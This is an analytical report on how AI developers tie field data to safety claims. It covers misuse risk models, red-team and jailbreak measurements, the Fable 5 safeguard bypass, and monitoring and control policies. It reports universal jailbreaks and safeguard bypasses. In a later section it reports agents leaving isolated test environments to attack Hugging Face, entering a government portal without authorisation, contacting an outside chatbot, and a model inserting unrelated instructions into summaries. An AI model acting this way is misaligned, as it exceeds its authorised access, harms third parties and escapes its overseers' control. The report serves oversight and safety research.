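| C2.2.3 | The risk model does not underestimate current risk |
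| C2.2.4 | It also bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail |
| C2.3 | The bound for one month ahead is below the threshold |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available |

The safety case depends heavily on C1, because C1 excludes skilled attackers, well-funded groups and every other path to harm. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for C2.2.1.2, C2.2.3 and C2.2.4.

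### From red-team hours to annual risk

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents path Y. A red team, paid by the developer to get around its safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red team member, a curve shows requests fulfilled against time spent.

The developer measures bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to search. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team works out how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

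Published figures for the effort needed to get past safeguards vary widely. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past an early version of its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, or 1% of the novice's maximum budget.

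AISI's testers are specialists, so the six-hour figure doesn't estimate how long a novice would take. But once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, novices can use it without having to find one themselves.

Clymer and colleagues convert the curves into annual risk with four equations. The second appears here in corrected form.

1. U = R(post) − R(none)
2. R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
3. R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
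4. p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every number of requests r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | Uplift, the expected annual damage that the assistant adds |
| R(none), R(post) | Expected annual damage without the assistant, and with the assistant and its safeguards |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt |
| t, f(t) | Time an actor invests in an attempt, and the probability density of that time |
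| p_none(t), p_pre(t), p_post(t) | Probability of success after time t with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far |
| Q | Requests per unit of time that a novice makes to an unprotected assistant |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, a random variable |

In Equation 4, safeguards delay the actor. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 90 requests take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would have had after 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Because E(r) varies between people, the developer has to average over all its values, since using only the mean would hide the few who get through quickly.

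As printed, equation 2 contains p_pre, the curve for an unprotected assistant. This is almost certainly a mistake, because R(none) is the risk without any assistant, and the paper defines p_none but never uses it in an equation. The invented example below shows how much the choice of curve matters. It assumes 20 attempts a year, $1 billion of damage per success, and safeguards that triple the time an attempt takes.

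| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected annual damage | | $26 million | $560 million | $160 million |

The corrected equation gives an uplift of 160 − 26, or $134 million a year. The printed one gives 160 − 560, or −$400 million, so the assistant would seem to prevent damage, and any safeguard that slowed attackers at all would pass every threshold.

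A smaller problem remains after the correction. If the safeguards blocked everything, equation 4 would set p_post to zero and the uplift would be −$26 million. But the people blocked would stop using the assistant and work as they would have without it. The developer should therefore use the higher of p_post and p_none at each value of t.

### Three months to the threshold

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to whatever a novice could find or buy. If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

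Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak removes all protection at a chosen moment. Risk then rises gradually because attempts take time. With their example parameters, risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards fail.

If correction takes one month, the developer must notice the failure within two months (3 − 1 = 2). This limit follows from the paper's figures but is not stated in the paper. The numbered claims omit it because the month in C2.1 begins only when the developer identifies the risk. A footnote counts the time taken to notice the failure as part of that month, which would leave two months to spare, but a developer that relies on this should write it into the claim.

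The wording of C2.1 also varies. In the paper's summary, the month begins when risk is increasing towards the threshold, but in the full argument it begins when risk is above the threshold. Only the first version supports C2, because under the second, risk could stay above the threshold for a month without the developer breaking its promise.

A developer that tests its safeguards once a quarter could miss the two-month limit. Weekly tests would give it about eight chances to find a failure within that limit. If the tests are independent, each needs about a 31% chance of finding the failure for the developer to have a 95% chance of noticing it in time. Tests that repeat the same attacks every week would not be independent.

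The three-month figure is uncertain. The printed pseudo-code seems to count progress made before the failure twice. If an actor has a 2% chance of success when the safeguards fail and that chance should later rise to 5%, the code would give 7%. If the actual simulation does the same, it exaggerates the risk, and the true delay is longer. But the delay is shorter if a new jailbreak attracts more attempts, which Clymer and colleagues assume it does not. It is also shorter if the safeguards have already weakened and risk is close to the threshold when they fail. The developer should therefore rerun the simulation whenever its risk estimate changes.

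### A register of eight indicators

Clymer and colleagues want a continuous estimate of risk, but they do not attach a separate field metric to each claim. The register below is a new, untested proposal.

| Indicator | Claim | Threshold, or what is needed to set one |
|---|---|---|
| How many times longer an attempt takes with safeguards, from red-team results | C2.3 | The multiple at which uplift reaches the risk threshold |
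| Time from a bypass first working to the developer noticing it | C2.2 | Two months with the simulation's example parameters |
| Time from the first public report of a working bypass to its repair | C2.1 | One month, with a warning at 10 days |
| Broad bypasses that outsiders find before the red team | C2.2.1 | One that takes a novice less time than the red team's curve predicts |
| Test requests that get past the live safeguards | C2.2.1.3 | 20 of 500, if the tested version let 2% through |
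| Share of traffic that passes through the classifiers | C3 | 100%, apart from accounts with an approved exemption |
| Confirmed misuse outside the tested request categories | C1 or C2.2.1.2 | One case in which the assistant gave substantial help |
| Time a banned user needs to return | C2.2.2 | The time per ban that the developer assumed in the main test |

The first threshold comes from working backwards through the risk model. In the invented example, suppose the success rate with an unprotected assistant is 1.75% after six weeks and 7% after six months. If the safeguards only double the time an attempt takes, instead of tripling it, the uplift rises from $134 million to about $220 million. With a risk threshold of $200 million, C2.3 becomes false when that multiple falls to slightly above two.

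The 10-day warning for repairs comes from Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. It expected repairs to take weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness. In the simulated case, if such a repair takes three months, no detection is fast enough, and the developer has to restrict access until the repair is done.

Bypasses found by outsiders don't necessarily refute C2.2.1.4, the claim they seem to belong under, because it concerns average competence. Suppose 100,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a broad bypass in a given month. About ten will succeed, even if every red-team member is far more skilled than any of them. If one of the ten publishes the bypass, evasion takes everyone less time than the red team's curve predicts, and C2.2.1 fails. C2.2.1.4 is therefore too weak to support C2.2.1.

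Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers in its public challenge were not the deployed ones, which were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests. A developer can address this gap by replaying the test requests against the live system. If 2% got through in the earlier test and the safeguards are equally effective now, about 10 of 500 should get through, and 20 or more would do so by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

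Even when classifiers filter nearly all traffic, the unfiltered remainder can be dangerous. If 99.9% of 100 million daily requests pass through the classifiers, 100,000 do not. Anthropic expects a novice's weapons project to need dozens of queries, so one unfiltered route could be enough. Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the real-time classifiers. The safety case needs a separate claim for these exemptions, for example that nobody else can use the accounts, and Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials.

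When misuse falls outside the tested categories, the claim it contradicts depends on the case. Help along a different path contradicts C1, while an unexpected kind of request along path Y contradicts C2.2.1.2. Fraud is one category that can easily fall outside a test. Anthropic lists fraud without malware as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers cover some of the topics on that list. AISI has tested fraud separately in more than 20,000 runs on 14 models, scoring whether the answers were directly usable and whether they gathered information better than a basic web search.

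Logs are a poor source for the last indicator because they show only the returning banned users whom the developer recognises, and those may be the careless ones. Repeating the ban test whenever the identity checks change is better.

### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Before the release, testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers' access. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

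In the register, this is a bypass that outsiders found first, although Amazon's researchers were not novices. At least 18 days passed between the report and the model's return, which exceeds the 10-day warning level. But nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 during that time. The indicator should count only the days on which a bypass works on an available model. In this case, that was less than two weeks.

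The same-day suspension shows that a developer can restrict access much faster than C2.1 requires, but it removed the model for everyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the repair, a new classifier, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Repair time does not reflect how severe a bypass was. In one bypass, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no uplift. A developer could therefore set repair deadlines by severity.

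Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily it can be obtained and turned into an attack. The sum of these scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November. CNAS wants US agencies to receive reports of bypasses, reproduce the attacks and assess their severity. This would also give the repair indicator a start date that the developer does not control.

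The severity of a bypass depends on the baseline. Anthropic's draft measures an attacker's gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, so the same bypass can become less severe as other models improve. In 2025, Anthropic measured weapons risks against a fixed baseline of the tools attackers had in 2023. With a moving baseline, several developers could each release a dangerous model and correctly report little uplift over the others. A fixed baseline prevents this but doesn't show what one developer could achieve by withdrawing its model, so it's worth reporting results against both baselines.

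### Hidden misuse, guesswork and fast harms

Misuse that gets past every classifier goes uncounted. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating risk from red-team results instead of a count of real misuse, but their estimate then depends on the red team finding what attackers find.

The developer can at least estimate how much its monitoring misses. Anthropic, for example, planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the traffic of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn money by reporting bypasses. If the classifiers flag 30 of 40 known bypasses, the developer should assume that they miss a quarter of the bypasses used by real attackers, and probably more, because attackers have more reason to hide than bounty participants do.

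A more basic problem is that experts have to estimate three of the risk model's inputs: the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to invest. Capability tests inform only some of the other inputs. If the number of attempts and the damage are each wrong by a factor of three, the true uplift in the example could be between about $15 million and $1.2 billion. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk from such weapons were not feasible, and it set itself a largely qualitative standard.

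Clymer and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that developers can choose cautious values. They add that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

This defence is stronger for changes in risk than for the level of risk. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every term, so they cancel when the developer divides today's uplift by the uplift at release. If this ratio has doubled, the safeguards or the success rates have changed, even if the dollar figures are in doubt. The ratio is misleading if a new jailbreak also attracts more attempts.

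The response policy fails against harms that take only days, a problem Clymer and colleagues acknowledge and leave for future work. It already matters for cyberattacks, because the Astra models, without safeguards, typically needed less than two days to break into AISI's hardened test network. Even a one-week response would come after such an attack.

Anthropic considers it possible that a novice could quickly obtain a detailed plan from a model and then carry it out over months without further help from it. It thinks sustained advice is far more likely to help and provisionally excluded the faster route from its main analysis. If the faster route works, the harm might occur three months after a jailbreak appears, but the developer could prevent it only in the first week. The simulation would not show this, because it assumes that an attacker's progress depends on which assistant is available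 at the time.

The main safeguard test has the same weakness. After deployment, the hypothetical developer repairs known bypasses every 24 hours. In the test, it also repairs them after every three fulfilled requests, because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three a day. A user who collects 30 useful answers on the first day would get all of them before the next repair. The test would then overestimate the safeguards, and C2.2.1.3 would be false.

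For fast harms, a developer needs to claim either that its safeguards block the first useful answer or that it can suspend access within hours, and it needs indicators for both. Clymer and colleagues also mention measures outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure, that reduce the chance that misuse succeeds or the damage it causes.

### Uplift with the safeguards on

Better experiments could replace some of the guesses. In a position paper, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use studies with people to measure harmful capability uplift, which they define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A study would need one group without the assistant, one with an unprotected version and one with the safeguards on to supply the risk model's three success curves. At a success rate of 1%, 300 participants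 would produce only about three successes, so researchers would have to measure progress on safe intermediate tasks instead.

Such studies could also test the simulation's assumption that an assistant whose safeguards have failed is as useful as one that never had any. Anthropic's challenge suggests this assumption is pessimistic. On seven of the eight questions, answers obtained through jailbreaks scored lower on average than those of a model without safeguards, and their total score was about 69% of that model's. However, participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the figures may understate what a persistent attacker could get.

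Researchers also define uplift differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the probability without it, which gives a ratio of about 6 in the invented example. Clymer and colleagues use a difference, which can show whether expected damage exceeds a threshold. The ratio cannot, because it would still be about 6 if both probabilities were a thousand times smaller.

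*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examines which safeguard is responsible when a biology assistant refuses a request. This matters to a company that adds its own filter to another developer's model. In one experiment, two of six combinations of model and filter met the study's criteria. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which without an added filter refused dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) 55.3 percentage points more often than matched harmless ones. One filter reduced this gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. A company that looked only at the final refusals might have set up an indicator for a filter that contributed nothing.

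The same two combinations also intervened too often. On 104 new pairs of requests, they blocked or altered the answers to 40.4% and 29.8% of the harmless requests, and the upper confidence bounds far exceeded the study's 20% limit. A developer that tightens its safeguards after a violation therefore also needs to measure the burden on legitimate users.

Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results and does not claim to have measured a reduction in biological risk. Mahato also tested whether language models could judge what remained in an answer after a filter had edited it. On controlled edits, the models identified the direction of the change 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. They were more accurate when asked simpler questions about one criterion at a time. Until automated graders pass such a test, a developer that uses them to score its red team's answers should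 have people check a random sample.

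## How far do AI developers tie field data to safety claims?

A register like the one proposed for misuse safeguards lists a field metric, a threshold and a response for each claim. The documents that AI developers published or applied in 2026 usually include some of these, but rarely all three for the same claim.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists capability thresholds and describes what a developer should be able to argue once a model crosses one. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The August report breaks its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists four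 ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. These accepted doubts are natural candidates for indicators, but "unlikely" and "low" give no value at which a measurement would falsify a claim.

OpenAI has written more about monitoring. In August, it told its staff to treat a likely breach of a critical security boundary as real and pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".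 According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, set blocking thresholds and pause a run automatically after a priority alert. They cover this type of training but not the use of models inside or outside the company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the alert thresholds described earlier for inability arguments. If a model's test results reach one, the company assesses how close the model is to the level of concern and prepares a response. Developers also publish system cards with most new models, but these mainly report tests from before release.

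| Document | Claim | Metric | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A "strong argument" that a named risk is contained | Pace of AI progress, for one capability threshold | Twice the baseline pace | Stronger protections, with delay in some cases |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Eight claims about misalignment | Monitoring of internal use | No number in the wording of the claims | Review in the next report |
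| OpenAI's August rule | Implicit: agents respect security boundaries | Alerts from training and tests | One likely breach that staff cannot dismiss in 30 minutes | Pause the activity |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | Left to each safety case | Whether models recognise tests | Blocking thresholds | Automatic pause after a priority alert |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The model is below a level of concern | Test results | An alert threshold below that level | Assessment and response plan |
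| System cards | The model is safe enough to release | Mostly tests from before release | Varies | Decisions on release and safeguards |

OpenAI's August rule is the closest to a safety performance indicator. It also follows the UL 4600 convention on the burden of proof, because staff must show that an alarm is false before the activity can continue. The rule still needs a written claim, so that engineers know which argument to revise after a breach.

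Many of the other metrics come from tests rather than from use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies typically provided for tests after deployment as well as before. Repeated tests cannot show what a model or its users have been doing.

### Why the policies contain so few numbers

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Its clearest numerical threshold is for automated AI research, and is met when progress reaches double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If AI systems normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, the threshold is a factor of 81. This metric is slow because its baseline covers at least three generations of models.

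Earlier versions of the policy had more numerical requirements, and Anthropic struggled to meet them. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review admitting that one set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, and that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. I think it was honest to drop a margin that nobody can measure, but the three-day delay is a weak reason for doubling the interval.

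Better measurements are possible. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and met the goal in October. Safeguard arguments depend on a red team finding what outsiders find, which this comparison tests. Outsiders will keep improving, so Anthropic would have to repeat the comparison regularly to turn it into an indicator.

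The responses are also conditional. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Whether a failed safety argument stops development therefore depends partly on competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about such constraints over commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of the policy, but whether the safety claim is true doesn't depend on who is in the lead.

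Developers have held back models without a published threshold for doing so. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such decisions may be wise, but without a published threshold outsiders cannot predict the next one or notice when a company should have made one and didn't.

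Another weakness is that the public analysis of a change could come about seven months after it, because a Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. Anthropic promises earlier updates in two situations, but both concern models with greater capabilities or risks than those it has already analysed, so neither covers a safeguard that becomes less effective on an existing model.

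### Three incidents and one assumption

Developers who test AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) assume that the agents stay within their authorised environment. Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 contradicted this assumption. In June an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In July agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot.

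The June and September dates come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The indicators in the table are new proposals, and only the 30-minute figure in the triggers comes from OpenAI.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal | 54 days, from 18 June to 11 August | Age of the oldest agent record that nobody has checked | 7 days |
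| Hugging Face | It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it | Share of tests with tools in which monitoring is on | Below 100% |
| Outside chatbot | 15 minutes | Time from the alert until the run stops | 30 minutes |

The July attack began during tests in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were inactive, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). An indicator for monitoring coverage would therefore have shown a violation before any agent escaped. Such an indicator is easy to collect and requires no theory of how agents might misbehave.

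OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what had happened. The replay also doesn't show how quickly the monitors would catch anything other than a repeat of this incident.

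In the new system, lightweight classifiers check all the monitored activity first. To address unfamiliar behaviour, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they do not flag to a more thorough reviewer. A metric needs this kind of independent second measurement. If the classifiers miss 100 events, the sample should include about five of them, enough to show that there is a problem. If they miss only ten, there is a 60% chance that the sample includes none, so it cannot be relied on to catch a rare breach.

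The June case needs a different indicator. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines and presumably had permission to go online, so an alarm for leaving an isolated environment would not have gone off. The claim has to be that agents do not get past other people's access restrictions. With a seven-day limit on unchecked records, OpenAI would have reviewed the case by 25 June, 47 days before it discovered the access, although the reviewer would still have had to recognise the access as unauthorised. OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government.

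In September the response failed after detection had worked. A person began to examine the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, the response took several times as long as the rule allowed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central switch that OpenAI has since built. The switch stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision and blocks all requests if it fails, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide.

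OpenAI also found earlier contacts with outside services that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. Some were interpreted as failed attempts to get out because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached the outside service. An indicator for this assumption should count every request that leaves the environment, whether or not the agent obtains anything.

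Deliberate tests could have contradicted the assumption before any agent did. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI kept a few connections open after the July attack for purposes such as logging, and its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of the connected services. The company resumed training in October without internet access.

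OpenAI has also used field data well. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Its incident reports are harder to learn from. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists an incident in which a research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries, but that count means little without the total number of summaries the model wrote.

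### What rules demand

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the missing links between field data and safety claims. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to monitor them after release and to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they have to update the justification. These conditions serve as defeaters, though the code doesn't call them that. But developers choose the conditions, and could make them too vague to observe.

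US state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. This deadline does not limit the time before discovery, which was the longest delay in the Australian case. The act also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, a weaker duty than submitting to an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and incident reports.

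OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to the risks covered by the Californian and European rules. In some cases, the process also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The July attack involved an internal research model, which shows why covering such models matters.

Anthropic has promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review would not cover outcomes, so a company could pass such a review even if a claim in its Risk Report were false. An audit of field indicators would have to recalculate some of the metrics from raw logs.

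The most specific US government guidance is voluntary. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices for incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include defining each agent's permitted scope and placing "canaries", or decoys, where no agent should go. Any contact with a decoy is evidence against the assumption that agents stay within bounds, so the natural threshold for this indicator is one contact. The practices also include shutdown policies for when monitors fail, which would have been relevant in July.

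### Do safety-case methods transfer to frontier AI?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In 2025, researchers at the University of York went further with the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It weighs safety together with other ethical concerns, connects the technical argument to the social setting, and builds on established safety practice. Assessors using this approach would consider who uses a model and for what, as well as its test scores.

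Feakins and colleagues, also at York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the form of a safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. They do not object to the transfer itself. On this view, the lack of field indicators is a fault in how developers have applied the method.

OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI models can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Experience with one model may therefore be weak evidence about the next. Vehicle engineers face a mild version of this problem after every software update, so they link data to the exact version. That helps less when a new model can do things its predecessor never attempted.

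The objection is much stronger for claims about a model's hidden intentions than for claims about the protections around it. Hidden intentions have no obvious field metric, and a good record may only show that the model has had no opportunity to act on them. But developers can use network logs to check that no request leaves a test environment, whatever the model intends. Safety-case methods should therefore transfer best to these protections, and developers could start there.

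Other critics fear false assurance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that the industry has to look beyond rules to its underlying culture. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined people can game any set of rules. Mowshowitz is unsure that OpenAI's training guidelines would be enough, but writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

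Field indicators partly address this fear, because a measurement can show that the people who wrote the argument were wrong. That works only if they set the threshold in advance and somebody else can see the result. Outsiders can criticise OpenAI's slow response in September because both the 30-minute rule and the actual delay are public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could require its members to publish both their thresholds and their results.
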